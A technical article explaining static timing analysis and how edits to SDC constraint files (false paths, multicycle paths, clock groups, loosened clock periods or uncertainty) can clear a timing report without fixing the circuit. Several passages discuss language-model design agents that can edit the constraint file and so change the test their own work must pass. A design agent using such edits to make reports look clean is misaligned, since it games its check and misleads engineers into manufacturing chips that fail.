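# Editing timing constraints to make a chip's timing report clean

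## How static timing analysis decides whether a chip is fast enough

Static timing analysis (STA) computes, without simulation, whether signals in a digital chip arrive in time. Designers run it many times during a project and again at sign-off, the final analysis used to decide whether to manufacture the chip. The STA tool reads a description of the circuit, with a delay for every gate and wire. It also reads a constraint file, which specifies the clock speed, how much time the circuitry outside the block being analyzed needs, and which paths are exempt from the normal check. When the resulting timing report shows that a path is too slow, an engineer can change the circuit to make the path faster or change the constraint file so that the path no longer has to be fast. Either change makes the report look clean. Language-model systems now run these tools, and some can edit both the circuit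 description and the constraint file.

### Setup and hold

Most digital chips are synchronous, meaning that a shared clock signal controls when they store data. The data is held in registers, small storage cells that copy their input to their output when the clock rises and keep that value until the next rise. Between registers lies combinational logic, gates without memory that compute new values from the registers' outputs. One rising edge of the clock launches a value from the source register, and a later edge, normally the next one, captures the result at the destination register. The signal must travel from one register through the logic to the other in the time between those two edges.

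A register's input must be stable around the capturing clock edge. The setup time is how long before the edge the value must have settled, and the hold time is how long after the edge it must stay unchanged. A value that arrives too late violates the setup requirement. If the next value arrives so soon that it replaces the old one before the register has safely stored it, it violates the hold requirement.

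Altera, a maker of FPGAs (chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture), sets out both checks in the documentation of its timing analyser. In slightly plainer words, the setup check is:

- arrival time = launch edge + clock latency to the source register + clock-to-output delay + logic delay
- required time = capture edge + clock latency to the destination register − setup time − uncertainty
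- setup slack = required time − arrival time

Clock latency is the time the clock signal takes to travel from its source to a register. The clock-to-output delay is the time a register takes to output its new value after a clock edge. Uncertainty is a safety margin for clock edges that come slightly early or late. Slack is how long before its deadline the data signal arrives, and negative slack is a violation. If the clock reaches both registers with the same latency, the two latencies cancel in the slack calculation.

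The hold check turns the subtraction round, because here the danger is an early arrival:

- required time = capture edge + clock latency to the destination register + hold time + uncertainty
- hold slack = arrival time − required time

The hold check uses the capture edge at which the register must not yet take in the new value. For two registers on the same clock, this is the edge that launched the value, so the check does not depend on the clock period. Slowing the clock therefore fixes setup violations but not hold violations, which engineers usually repair during layout by adding delay. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well coding agents repair timing, leaves out hold violations because changes to the source code have so little effect on them. The dispute over constraint edits is also mostly about setup, and from here on "slack" means setup slack.

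These delays vary with temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing differences, so designers repeat the analysis at several extreme combinations. Within each combination, the analyser uses pessimistic delays. In a setup check, for example, Intel's analyser assumes the maximum delay for the data and the minimum for the clock edge that captures it. Before placement and routing (the steps that give each gate a position and draw the wires), the wire delays are estimates, and Wang and colleagues found that designs that seemed to meet timing at that stage often failed after layout.

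### A path that fails by a tenth of a nanosecond

In this example, a clock has a period of 1.00 ns (a frequency of 1 GHz), and one path connects two registers with equal clock latency.

| Step | Time (ns) |
|---|---|
| Launch edge | 0.00 |
| Clock-to-output delay | + 0.08 |
| Logic delay | + 0.92 |
| **Arrival time** | **1.00** |
| Capture edge | 1.00 |
| Setup time | − 0.05 |
| Uncertainty | − 0.05 |
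| **Required time** | **0.90** |
| **Slack** | **− 0.10** |

The signal arrives 0.10 ns too late. The register's clock-to-output delay and setup time come from the manufacturer's cell library, the logic delay comes from this design's gates and wires, and the clock period and uncertainty come from the constraint file. An engineer can bring the slack to zero by either shortening the logic delay to 0.82 ns or changing the clock period in the constraint file from 1.00 to 1.10 ns.

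VLSIDA's *Reporting Timing*, a tutorial for the open-source OpenROAD design tools, shows a small instance of the same effect without commenting on it. It prints the report for one path twice, with a 10 ns clock and an arrival time of 1.74 ns in both. The slack is 6.01 ns in the first report, where the analyser subtracts 0.25 ns of uncertainty, and 6.26 ns in the second, where the uncertainty is zero but the circuit is unchanged.

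### From one path to the whole chip

A large design has too many paths to examine one by one, so the analyser works through the gates in order. For each gate output, it keeps only the latest arrival time, which is the largest sum of an input's arrival time and the delay from that input. This covers every path in one sweep. The method is fast because it ignores what the gates compute, so a path that no combination of inputs could exercise counts as much as any other.

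The report then summarizes the result in a few figures. AMD's *Setup Area (Max Delay Analysis)* (2022) defines them for its own FPGA tools. An endpoint is the register or output port where a path finishes. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the worst path in the design and can be positive despite its name. Total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the worst violations at each failing endpoint, so an endpoint with forty late paths counts only once. Suppose the example path sits in a block with two other failing endpoints, at −0.04 and −0.02 ns. The block has three failing endpoints, a WNS of −0.10 ns and a TNS of −0.16 ns.

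WNS also gives an estimate of the speed the circuit could sustain. Wang and colleagues define the effective clock period as the constrained period minus WNS, counting WNS as zero once timing is met. The example block has a constrained period of 1.00 ns and a WNS of −0.10 ns, so its effective period is 1.10 ns, or about 909 MHz. *LATCH* (Gu, Youngman and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses language models to improve the timing of finished FPGA layouts, computes the achievable frequency from the same subtraction.

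All of these figures cover only the endpoints that the analysis reaches. If the example path drops out of the analysis, WNS in that block improves to −0.04 ns and TNS to −0.06 ns, exactly as if someone had fixed the path. AMD's summary also prints the total number of endpoints analysed, which deserves more attention than it tends to get. If that total falls from 40,000 to 31,000 for the same block, a report of no violations covers 9,000 fewer endpoints.

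By default, static timing analysis (STA) checks every path. Intel's *AN 584* (2021), a guide to meeting timing on FPGAs, describes the starting assumptions: every path is valid, every path has a single clock cycle, and all clocks are related to one another. These assumptions are often stricter than the design needs. A register may take in a new value only every second cycle, or a configuration signal may change once at power-up and never again. To detect such cases, the analyser would have to work out how the circuit behaves over time, which is what makes simulation slow and what STA is meant to avoid. It therefore assumes the worst case, which AMD's *Specifying Timing Exceptions* (2025) gives as the reason for the one-cycle rule.

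The pessimism can be severe when a path runs from one clock to another. In an example from the Altera and Intel documentation, one capture edge at 10 ns follows a launch edge at 3 ns, and another at 20 ns follows a launch edge at 19 ns. The analyser applies the tighter limit, so the logic must always finish within 1 ns, even when 7 ns is available.

### What the constraint file does

The constraint file, usually written in a format called Synopsys Design Constraints (SDC), corrects these assumptions where they are wrong and supplies facts that no circuit description contains. It defines the clocks and gives the input and output delays, which are the share of the cycle used by circuitry outside the block. It also lists timing exceptions, which remove or relax the one-cycle check on chosen paths. A false path is exempt from analysis, a multicycle path gets more than one cycle, and a clock group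 removes the check on paths between clocks in different groups.

Sign-off analysis is the last of several programs to read this file. McLellan (2013) points out in *Don’t Shoot Yourself in the Foot With Timing Exceptions* that exceptions also guide synthesis (the step that turns register-transfer-level code, or RTL, into gates) and nowadays placement and routing. When the constraints leave a path little time, these tools choose larger and faster gates, place its cells close together and connect them with direct wires. They can use smaller gates and longer wires on a path with time to spare.

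The constraints file sets both the goal for the tools that build the circuit and the test the circuit must pass. AMD's *Understanding Timing Reports* (2022) describes the summary as showing the design's timing "compared to the constraints provided". A clean report therefore means that the circuit satisfies the file, but it doesn't show whether the file describes the chip that people will actually use.

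Because constraints guide both optimization and the timing report, a wrong exception can slow a path as well as hide its failure. Suppose an engineer wrongly declares the example path, which has a slack of −0.10 ns, to be a false path and runs the flow again. The tools no longer have to keep the path even that fast. They may slow it down to save area, and the shortfall can grow to 0.2 or 0.3 ns without appearing in the report.

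### Missing exceptions and wrong exceptions

McLellan distinguishes two mistakes, one much more serious than the other. The first is failing to declare an exception for a path that deserves one. The tools then try to meet a deadline that does not matter, and if they succeed, the chip works but is somewhat larger or uses somewhat more power than necessary. The second is declaring an exception for a path whose timing does matter, which can result in "non-functional silicon that apparently passes all verification successfully".

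The fault goes undetected because none of the usual checks covers it. RTL simulation normally treats logic as instantaneous, so it cannot reveal a late signal. Comparing the gates against the RTL establishes that they compute the same function but does not check delay. STA would have caught the fault, but the exception makes it skip the path. McLellan's article recommends a commercial tool for verifying exceptions and gives no count of chips lost this way, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is enough to establish the asymmetry.

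A missing exception can still do harm. Intel notes that the tools may optimise the irrelevant paths first, which can cause paths that matter to miss their deadlines. The engineer then sees a violation on a real path that was caused by a missing exception for a different one. The engineer loses time, sometimes a lot, but the violation is visible in the report and the chip does not go to manufacture in that state.

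Deleting a line from the constraints file can be as dangerous as adding one. A missing exception makes the check too strict, but a missing clock or port delay leaves the affected paths unchecked. According to Intel's guide, the analyser does not analyse unconstrained paths, and a file that omits required constraints may produce a report with no violations.

Editing constraints is still a normal part of timing closure, the work of changing a design until the analysis shows no violations. Gu and colleagues list constraints among the things an engineer modifies during this work, along with placement, routing and physical optimisation. In its *Clock Relationship Summary*, Efinix, another FPGA maker, tells users with negative slack to leave the clock period alone and to adjust the constraints in the SDC file or modify the design. AMD also accepts exceptions, but says they "must not be added to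 hide real timing problems". The same line of text can be a valid exception or hide a real problem, depending on how the circuit behaves, and the constraints file does not record that behaviour.

### An agent in the loop

A design agent is a language-model system that edits design files and runs chip-design tools in a loop. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this loop in a system from NVIDIA. The agent edits the files, an evaluator runs the tools, and the system either commits the new version or logs a failure, depending on an acceptance test. Then the cycle repeats. On a collection of RTL tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first iteration to 100%, counting as passed a task whose own test was defective. The tasks concerned function rather than timing, but the result shows how thoroughly such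 a loop can satisfy the test it is given.

The natural acceptance test for timing closure is a report with no negative slack. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested read the report, find the failing path in the RTL, rewrite that part, check that the new code behaves like the old, and rerun the analysis. The constraint file stays fixed. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026, closed 53.3% of 30 small tasks, and no agent closed 23% of them. Newer models may well do better, but it still matters a good deal which files an agent may edit, because changing one line of the constraint file can clear the report when fixing the circuit would take a new adder architecture.

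Other projects give the agent more control over the design. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an agent built a complete processor from a 219-word requirements document, which asked for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and made the agent responsible for both the RTL and the physical design. The processor met timing at 1.48 GHz. The shortfall is easy to see because people had written the target into the requirements document. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark with only pilot results so far, goes further and includes tasks in which the agent may edit the RTL, the SDC file, the floorplan and the tool settings. This makes sense because negative slack after routing can come from a badly structured circuit or from an incorrect constraint, which changes to the circuit cannot fix.

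Gu and colleagues leave all analysis to deterministic software that their agent can call but not rewrite. This protects the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic on a wrong constraint can still produce a clean report. An agent with write access to the constraint file can also change part of the test its own work must pass. This leaves open what would make a clean report trustworthy when the agent can edit the constraints.

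## What false paths, multicycle paths and clock groups remove from the analysis

A timing exception consists of a command that sets a new rule and a selection of the paths it applies to. The usual selectors are `-from` (where a path starts), `-to` (where it ends) and `-through` (a pin or wire along the way). A path must match all the selectors on the line. The analyser applies the rule without checking whether the circuit justifies it.

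This section uses the path that misses its deadline by 0.10 ns to illustrate each command. Its source register is `src` and its destination register is `dst`. Synthesis tools commonly add `_reg` to register names, so the constraints refer to `src_reg` and `dst_reg`.

### False paths

```
set_false_path -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
```

This line removes the path from the analysis, so WNS and TNS improve as if someone had fixed the path, and the block has two failing endpoints instead of three. The total number of endpoints analysed falls by one only if no other path ends at `dst`. Many registers have several incoming paths, so a narrow false path can leave that total unchanged. The line also removes the path from the optimisation flow, as Microchip's *Timing Exceptions* notes.

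The analyser normally keeps only the latest arrival time at each point, so it needs extra bookkeeping to leave out one path. *HeteroExcept* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on faster timing analysis, describes the usual method. At each pin, the analyser keeps a separate arrival time for signals that have already passed the first point named in an exception. When those signals pass the last named point, it discards that time and reports the worst of the remaining arrivals. Thousands of exceptions can make OpenSTA, an open-source analyser, three times slower.

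Engineers often have good reasons for declaring a false path. One is that no signal can ever travel along it, as in this fragment of Verilog, a common language for RTL:

```
assign m = sel ? b : a;         // first multiplexer
assign y = sel ? slow(m) : c;   // second multiplexer
```

A multiplexer passes on one of two inputs, depending on a select signal. When `sel` is 0, `a` reaches `m`, but the second multiplexer ignores the slow logic. When `sel` is 1, the second multiplexer uses the slow logic, but `m` carries `b`. The route from `a` through the slow logic to `y` therefore never operates, yet STA times it. Guo and colleagues exempt a circuit of this shape by naming one pin on each multiplexer:

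```
set_false_path -through MUX0/in0 -through MUX1/in1
```

Designers write false-path constraints by hand because finding every false path in a circuit is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast on all large circuits.

An article in Semiconductor Engineering describes a variant in which every valid path has one slow stretch and one fast one. The route through both slow stretches would miss its setup deadline, and the route through both fast ones might violate hold, but the circuit never uses either, so the designer exempts both. However, McLellan warns that such a path may be false in only one implementation of the circuit, and that the exception can hide glitches (brief wrong values) that STA would have caught.

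Another common reason for a timing exception is that a signal does not change. If software writes a configuration register at power-up and never again, it makes no difference whether the new value takes 1 ns or 50 ns to spread. But McLellan notes that very few signals are truly static, and that most of the supposedly static ones do change, though rarely, for instance during manufacturing test. If software switches modes while the chip is running, the registers downstream can store a mixture of the old and new settings.

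False paths also cover signals that cross between clocks with no fixed relation. VLSIDA's *STA Timing Constraints* lists two more examples, a reset that may begin at any moment and a control signal that only a slow test mode uses.

None of these reasons applies to the example path. `dst` captures its input at 1.00 ns and needs a stable value from 0.95 ns, but the signal settles at 1.00 ns. The register may store the new bit, store the old one, or become metastable, with an output that hovers between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. If the path carries one bit of a 32-bit word, some bits can be new and others old, which gives a number that the logic never computed. Because the report uses pessimistic delays, the chip may well work on a laboratory bench and fail when it is hot or its supply voltage drops.

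The standard timing report omits the path, so an engineer has to ask for it. Altera's *report_exceptions (::quartus::sta)* describes a command that lists timing exceptions and shows false paths with the slack they would have without the exception. For the example path, the command would show a slack of −0.10 ns.

A false path differs from an unconstrained path, for which the tool has no timing requirement. A tutorial series on FPGA timing at billauer.co.il recommends declaring a false path wherever a path needs no timing, so that the number of unconstrained paths stays at zero unless there is a mistake. This is sensible, but it means the command that clears a violation can also clear the warning about an unchecked path.

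### Multicycle paths

```
set_multicycle_path 2 -setup -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
```

A setup multiplier of 2 moves the capture edge from 1.00 to 2.00 ns. Subtracting 0.05 ns each for setup time and uncertainty gives a required time of 1.90 ns. The signal still arrives at 1.00 ns, so the slack rises from −0.10 to +0.90 ns.

The same line also moves the hold check, because by default the analyser places it one clock edge before the setup check. For an ordinary path, that is the edge at 0.00 ns, which launched the data. Moving the setup check to 2.00 ns moves the hold check to 1.00 ns, so the new value must not reach `dst` until after that edge.

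Suppose the earliest possible arrival at `dst` is 0.90 ns and the hold time is 0.03 ns, and ignore uncertainty. The hold check now requires an arrival no earlier than 1.03 ns, so the path fails by 0.13 ns. A second line moves the hold check back by one cycle:

```
set_multicycle_path 1 -hold -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
```

| Multipliers | Setup slack (ns) | Hold edge (ns) | Hold slack (ns) |
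|---|---|---|---|
| None | − 0.10 | 0.00 | + 0.87 |
| Setup 2 | + 0.90 | 1.00 | − 0.13 |
| Setup 2, hold 1 | + 0.90 | 0.00 | + 0.87 |
| Setup 2, hold 2 | + 0.90 | − 1.00 | + 1.87 |

For a path with N cycles, the matching hold multiplier is N − 1. Without it, the window for a valid arrival moves one cycle later but doesn't widen, and the tools may add delay to a path that needed none. AMD's *Add a MultiCycle Path* warns that its tools can spend a long time repairing the resulting hold violations. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) contradicts itself on one page about how the setup multiplier affects hold analysis. The text says that a setup multiplier of 2 leaves the hold analysis unchanged, but the description of the diagram says that the hold edges move from 0 and 10 ns to 10 and 20 ns.

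The hold multiplier of 2 in the last row of the table is more dangerous than a missing hold multiplier, which produces a violation that people can see. A multiplier of 2 puts the check a full cycle before the launch, where practically no path can fail, so it can hide a real hold violation.

A register enable can make the two-cycle claim true. An enable is a signal that tells a register whether to respond to a clock edge. The following circuit adapts an example from the page on multicycle paths at billauer.co.il:

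```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  pre_en <= !pre_en;
  en     <= pre_en;
  if (en) begin
    src <= next_value;
    dst <= f(src);
  end
end
```

Here `en` is high in every second cycle. If `src` changes at 0.00 ns, neither register updates at the 1.00 ns edge, and `dst` captures the result at 2.00 ns, so the logic has two cycles to settle.

The tutorial requires the enable to control both registers. AMD's *Adding Multicycle Path Constraints* (2025) states a looser condition, that the source clock, the destination clock or both must lack an active edge in some cycles, though it also requires the exception to reflect how the design functions. An enable at one end is often not enough. If it controls only `dst`, `src` can change at 1.00 ns and `dst` captures that value at 2.00 ns, one cycle later. If it controls only `src`, `dst` may store a half-settled value at 1.00 ns, which is harmless only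 if nothing uses `dst` in that cycle.

A recipe from Intel (2022) selects multicycle paths by their destination alone. This works in Intel's circuit because the registers that hold the operands share an enable with the registers that hold the products. If an engineer copies the constraint into a design where an ordinary register also feeds one of those destinations, the constraint relaxes the path from that register too, even though it has only one cycle.

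If the example path has no enable, `dst` captures at 1.00 ns regardless of what the constraint file contains, but the tools may let the signal arrive as late as 1.90 ns. A path that was 0.10 ns late might then deliver every value a whole cycle late. Even when the exception is legitimate, the number of cycles can be wrong. The article in Semiconductor Engineering describes a three-cycle path that a designer declares as four, which produces a design that does not work.

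A multicycle exception still limits the path's delay, unlike a false-path exception. McLellan therefore recommends a multicycle exception when a supposedly false path is merely slow. It also leaves more evidence, because the path stays in the analysis and its endpoint stays in the total. A reader who looks up the path will find a requirement of 2.00 ns on a 1.00 ns clock.

### Clock groups

A clock group cannot exempt the example path, because grouping clocks removes only paths between different groups, and this path has the same clock at both ends. Suppose instead that `src` runs on `clk_a` and `dst` on `clk_b`. Both clocks come from the same phase-locked loop (PLL), a circuit that generates clocks from a reference clock, and they have aligned edges and a period of 1.00 ns. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the slack is still −0.10 ns.

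```
set_clock_groups -asynchronous -group {clk_a} -group {clk_b}
```

This line removes the path and every other path between the two clocks. Efinix's *set_clock_groups Constraint* gives the equivalent as two false-path commands, one in each direction. If 400 paths cross between `clk_a` and `clk_b` and 30 of them fail, the line removes all 400 from the analysis.

The command is appropriate when the clocks have no fixed phase relation, meaning that the time between their edges keeps changing. VLSIDA gives the example of a system clock and a separate oscillator that drives a serial port. Sooner or later, an edge of one clock falls just before an edge of the other, and no logic is fast enough for that interval. The designer has to make the crossing tolerate a badly timed signal, usually with a synchroniser:

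```
always @(posedge uart_clk) begin
  meta <= flag;   // flag changes on the system clock
  safe <= meta;
end
```

The first register, `meta`, may become metastable when `flag` changes too close to a clock edge. It then has nearly a full cycle to settle before `safe` copies it. The rest of the circuit reads only `safe`, so a change in `flag` reaches it a cycle or two late.

AMD's *About Clock Groups* (2023) cautions that using a clock group to ignore the timing between two clocks does not make the paths between them work in hardware. It tells designers to check that each crossing has a synchroniser or a suitable transfer protocol. Without one, the circuit is faulty even if the constraint describes the clocks correctly.

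Clocks from the same PLL usually have a fixed phase relation. Designers rely on this when they connect registers on two such clocks without a synchroniser, and only meeting timing protects those paths. If someone declares the clocks asynchronous, the tools may place the two registers far apart, and `dst` can capture wrong or metastable values in ordinary operation.

Clocks that share a source can still sometimes be put in separate groups. In an example on the clock-domain page at billauer.co.il, a PLL generates two clocks from an input clock. The path between the two PLL outputs has no synchroniser, so the tools must time it. The path from one output back to the input clock has a synchroniser, so the designer may put those two clocks in separate groups even though the tools could have timed them. The tutorial's test is whether the circuit has protection at the crossing, which seems a better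 guide than where the clocks come from. Every crossing between the groups needs that protection, because the grouping removes all paths between them from the analysis, including any unprotected ones.

Clock groups are also used when a chip selects one of several clocks. AMD's *Exclusive Clock Groups* (2023) explains that the analyser propagates all of the clocks through the selecting circuit at once, so it times combinations that the hardware can never produce. Declaring the clocks exclusive removes those combinations from the analysis. If the clocks also run elsewhere in the chip and exchange data there, the declaration removes those real paths too.

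Clock groups are less visible in reports than false paths and multicycle paths. Altera's exception report includes them only if the user asks for them. In AMD's tools, a clock group appears in the status column only when it overrides another exception, according to AMD's *Example* (2025).

### A loosened maximum delay

```
set_max_delay 1.10 -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
```

According to billauer.co.il, this command works like a clock period that applies only to the selected paths, rather than simply capping the logic delay as its name suggests. The analyser replaces the capture edge at 1.00 ns with a limit of 1.10 ns and still subtracts setup time and uncertainty, so the required time becomes 1.00 ns and the slack 0.00. A 1.10 ns clock would give the same slack, but on the chip the next edge still comes at 1.00 ns, and the signal is still 0.10 ns too late.

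Designers can legitimately use set_max_delay to tighten a requirement, for example to leave more margin, or to limit a delay between clocks that STA cannot otherwise time. AMD's *Clock Exceptions Precedence Over set_max_delay* (2022) describes a multi-bit counter value that crosses between unrelated clocks in Gray code, in which consecutive values differ in only one bit. If the receiving register captures the value during a change, it gets either the old value or the new one. But if one bit lags the others by more than a source clock period, changes from two successive values overlap, and the receiver can see a value that was never sent. The sending clock in AMD's example has a period of 5 ns, so the designer limits the delay to 5 ns. Raising the limit to 15 ns would remove this protection, even though the path would still appear to be constrained.

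AMD's example uses an option called `-datapath_only`, which leaves clock latency out of the calculation. According to billauer.co.il, the option also turns off the hold check, and AMD's tool then ignores any minimum delay the designer adds for those paths. This suits paths between unrelated clocks, but on a path within one clock, such as the example path, it would remove a hold check that the circuit needs.

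A maximum delay can also hide a violation when its limit is strict. Guo and colleagues explain that if the constraint starts at a pin in the middle of the logic, the analyser treats that pin as a new starting point with an arrival time of zero. Suppose the 0.92 ns of logic in the example consists of 0.45 ns followed by 0.47 ns, and an engineer sets a limit of 0.60 ns from the pin between them to `dst`. The second half passes because the analyser no longer adds the first half's delay to it, and the path of 1.00 ns disappears from the analysis. The constraint looks tighter because 0.60 is less than 1.00. AMD's tool issues a critical warning about such a split, but according to billauer.co.il, other tools may ignore the constraint without warning.

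An ordinary maximum delay is fairly easy to spot in a path report. The tutorial shows the report for a path with a 4 ns clock and a maximum delay of 3 ns. The report gives the requirement as 3 ns, marks the path as a maximum-delay path and repeats the exception on a separate line. For the loosened example path, the same fields would show 1.10 ns against a 1.00 ns clock. But that path now has zero slack, so it is no longer among the violations people usually look at.

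### Exceptions that match more paths than intended

Even a true claim can do damage if the selection is too broad. billauer.co.il works through a mistake that looks almost like good style. In the serial-port circuit, the crossing from `flag` to `meta` needs an exemption. A designer might write:

```
set_false_path -to [get_clocks uart_clk]
```

This matches every path that ends on `uart_clk`, including those that also start there. It therefore removes all the logic inside the serial port from the analysis, including the path from `meta` to `safe`, which must be short for the synchroniser to work reliably.

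Wildcards cause the same trouble with names. The pattern `cfg_*` may match 40 configuration registers that never change and also `cfg_count_reg`, a counter that changes every cycle. Each additional `-through` point narrows the selection. If the signal `m` in the multiplexer circuit also feeds other logic, leaving out the second `-through` exempts every path from `a`, including those the circuit uses.

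A pattern can also match too little. A misspelt name may match nothing, and billauer.co.il notes that the tools may give no warning. The default check then still applies, so the worst result is an unnecessary violation.

Altera's *Report Exceptions and Exceptions Reachability* describes reachability, the percentage of the start and end point pairs selected by an exception that have a path between them. If an exception selects 10 source registers and 20 destinations, and paths connect only 8 of the 200 pairs, its reachability is 4%. Altera treats a low figure as a sign that the exception may be too broad. Reachability cannot detect a false claim, however. The false path exception from `src` to `dst` selects one pair, and a path connects that pair, so its reachability is 100%.

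### When two exceptions cover the same path

Large constraint files often contain several lines that match the same path. AMD's *Timing Exceptions Precedence and Priority Rules* (2025) ranks clock groups first, then false paths, then maximum and minimum delays, and multicycle paths last. Intel's *Timing Exception Precedence* puts false paths ahead of clock groups but gives the two equal priority in most cases. In both systems, commands that remove a check take priority over commands that set one.

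This ranking makes an incorrect false path hard to undo by adding constraints. Suppose a colleague notices that the path from `src` to `dst` is untimed and adds a maximum delay of 1.00 ns. The new constraint has no effect, because the false path takes precedence wherever it appears in the file. The same can happen to the Gray-coded bus. If someone later puts its two clocks in separate groups, the 5 ns limit no longer applies but stays in the file, where a reader may assume it still works.

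When two commands of the same type apply to a path, the more specific one generally takes precedence. In AMD's worked example, one command gives four cycles to every path ending at a certain register, and another gives three cycles to the paths that reach it from one particular source. Those paths get three cycles, and a false path exempts the paths from another source altogether. The more specific limit can also be the looser one. For example, a limit of 1.10 ns between two named registers overrides a limit of 0.95 ns on the whole clock. According to AMD's *Exceptions Priority Example* (2026), extra `-through` points do not change the precedence in AMD's tool, and the analyser applies the tightest constraint.

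These rules can change between versions of a tool, so the same constraint file can produce different checks on the same circuit after an upgrade. Intel's software has a separate command that limits the delay of data between clocks. A false path overrode that limit up to version 21.2, but no longer does as of version 21.3.

Two other commands, `set_case_analysis` and `set_disable_timing`, switch off the analysis of parts of a circuit, and AMD gives them precedence over all the exceptions. A search of the file for `set_false_path` would miss both.

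The exception reports show some of these conflicts. Altera's report marks each exception as complete, partially overridden, fully overridden or invalid (no path matches it). AMD's tool can list ignored exceptions, but according to AMD's *report_exceptions*, the list omits those that other exceptions only partly override.

### Exceptions that become false later

An exception describes how the circuit behaves, and the circuit can change while the exception stays the same. Suppose an engineer wants twice the throughput from the two-cycle path with the enable and removes `if (en)` from the code. `src` and `dst` now update every cycle, but a multicycle exception that names the two registers still applies, and the report still shows +0.90 ns of slack. Nobody has edited the constraint file, so comparing it with the previous version shows no difference.

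Smaller changes can have the same effect. billauer.co.il describes a reset that acts whether or not the enable is high. In one version of the circuit, the reset makes a register change in consecutive cycles, which breaks the two-cycle assumption. In another example, nobody changes the RTL or the constraints, but the synthesis tool removes `pre_en` as redundant and makes `en` toggle by itself. The constraint selects every register that `en` feeds, which now includes `en` itself, so the paths from the enable to the registers it controls get two cycles when they need to work in one.

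Other changes fail safely. If the tool renames `en`, the same selection may match nothing, and the one-cycle check returns. Changes that bring new paths under an exception, or alter how the existing ones behave, cause trouble because they don't make the report worse.

An old exception can also apply to clocks added later. In a post on Altera's community forum, Altera_Forum describes a clock-group command that names only one group, which in Altera's tool separates that clock from every other clock in the design. If someone later adds a related clock, the paths between the two are automatically exempt. Altera_Forum recommends always naming at least two groups, so that the exemption covers only clocks the designer had in mind.

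A design agent can cause all of this without permission to edit the constraint file. It can remove an enable, connect new logic to a supposedly static register, or rename a register so that it matches `cfg_*`. Each of these ordinary RTL edits can make a violation disappear from the timing report even though the constraints have not changed.

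## How clock definitions and input and output delays set the target

Exceptions change the check on selected paths. For every other path, the clock definitions set the deadline, together with the input and output delays at the edges of the block. Some of these constraints describe the circuit, such as the ratio of a clock divider, which an engineer can check against the RTL. Others, such as the clock frequency, are product requirements that an engineer cannot confirm from the circuit.

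### The clock period

```
create_clock -name clk -period 1.00 [get_ports clk]
```

This line defines a clock with a period of 1.00 ns on the port `clk`. *SDC Commands*, from the documentation for the open-source FPGA toolset Verilog to Routing, states that the clock rises at 0 and falls halfway through the period unless the engineer gives another waveform. Microchip's *create_clock* notes that the analyser carries this waveform to every register the clock drives.

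Lengthening the clock period to 1.10 ns brings the example path's slack to zero, but lowers the target frequency from 1 GHz to 909 MHz. The edit also adds 0.10 ns of slack to every other one-cycle path on the clock, so the block's other two failing endpoints, at −0.04 and −0.02 ns, now pass with 0.06 and 0.08 ns to spare. No gate has to move. In a routine Intel describes, the engineer edits the constraint file, reloads it and reruns timing analysis on the existing placement.

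The edit is correct if the finished chip will run at 909 MHz. If its clock generator still produces an edge every 1.00 ns, `dst` captures data as early as before and the path still fails.

LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure*, a guide for an open-source chip design flow, recommends lengthening the clock period to remove setup violations, but only if the design has no hard frequency requirement. For example, a USB 1.1 block needs a 48 MHz clock, or a period of 20.83 ns, to comply with the USB specification. If the block passes only at 22 ns, it can have a clean report at 45.5 MHz and still be too slow to use for USB.

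Engineers also set the period shorter than the product needs. Intel's *Timing Closure Methodology for Advanced FPGA Designs* (2021) suggests this for blocks compiled separately, because it leaves room for delays that can't be predicted until the blocks are combined. LibreLane accepts one constraint file for placement and routing and another for sign-off, so the target during placement and routing can be tighter than the one in the final check. A reader therefore has to know the product's required frequency to judge a change to the period. If the product needs 1 GHz, a change from 0.95 to 1.00 ns may only restore the real requirement, while a change from 1.00 to 1.10 ns makes the target slower than the product needs.

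### Uncertainty and latency

```
set_clock_uncertainty 0.05 [get_clocks clk]
```

The University of Southampton's *Full Chip Synthesis* defines clock uncertainty as skew plus jitter. Skew is the difference between the times a clock edge reaches two registers, and jitter is the variation in edge timing from cycle to cycle. The university's example allows 1 ns of uncertainty on a 20 ns clock, or 5% of the cycle, the same share as in the example path.

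Skew can help a path: if the clock reaches `dst` late, the signal from `src` has more time. But a path in the opposite direction then has less time (WPI lecture *Timing Analysis*, 2024). Before the clock network exists, nobody knows which paths will gain time, so the analysis counts the skew against all of them.

Deleting the line above moves the required time from 0.90 to 0.95 ns and the slack from −0.10 to −0.05 ns. This halves the violation by removing the whole margin for jitter and variation in the clock, although the clock edges on the chip still vary as much as before.

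Engineers have a good reason to reduce the uncertainty later in the project. VLSIDA starts with 0.25 ns and switches the analyser to the clock network's actual delays once the network exists. The skew then appears in the latencies of the two registers, so keeping it in the uncertainty would count it twice. The tutorial says engineers usually then set the uncertainty to zero or a smaller value. Zero is too low unless the analysis allows for jitter elsewhere, because laying out the clock network does not remove jitter in the clock source. Suppose the 0.05 ns consists of 0.03 ns for skew and 0.02 ns for jitter, and the clock reaches both registers through the finished network at the same moment. The justified uncertainty is then 0.02 ns, and the example path still fails by 0.07 ns.

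The same line also affects the hold check, because Verilog to Routing applies an uncertainty without a `-setup` or `-hold` option to both checks. A short path with an earliest arrival of 0.06 ns and a hold time of 0.03 ns fails the hold check by 0.02 ns with the uncertainty and passes by 0.03 ns without it. An engineer who deletes the line to improve setup slack can also hide this hold failure, which a slower clock will not fix on the finished chip.

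Clock latency has two parts. Source latency is the delay from the clock's real origin, such as an oscillator on the circuit board, to the point where the constraint file defines the clock. Network latency is the delay through the clock network on the chip. Verilog to Routing calculates network latency itself and accepts only source latency from the file.

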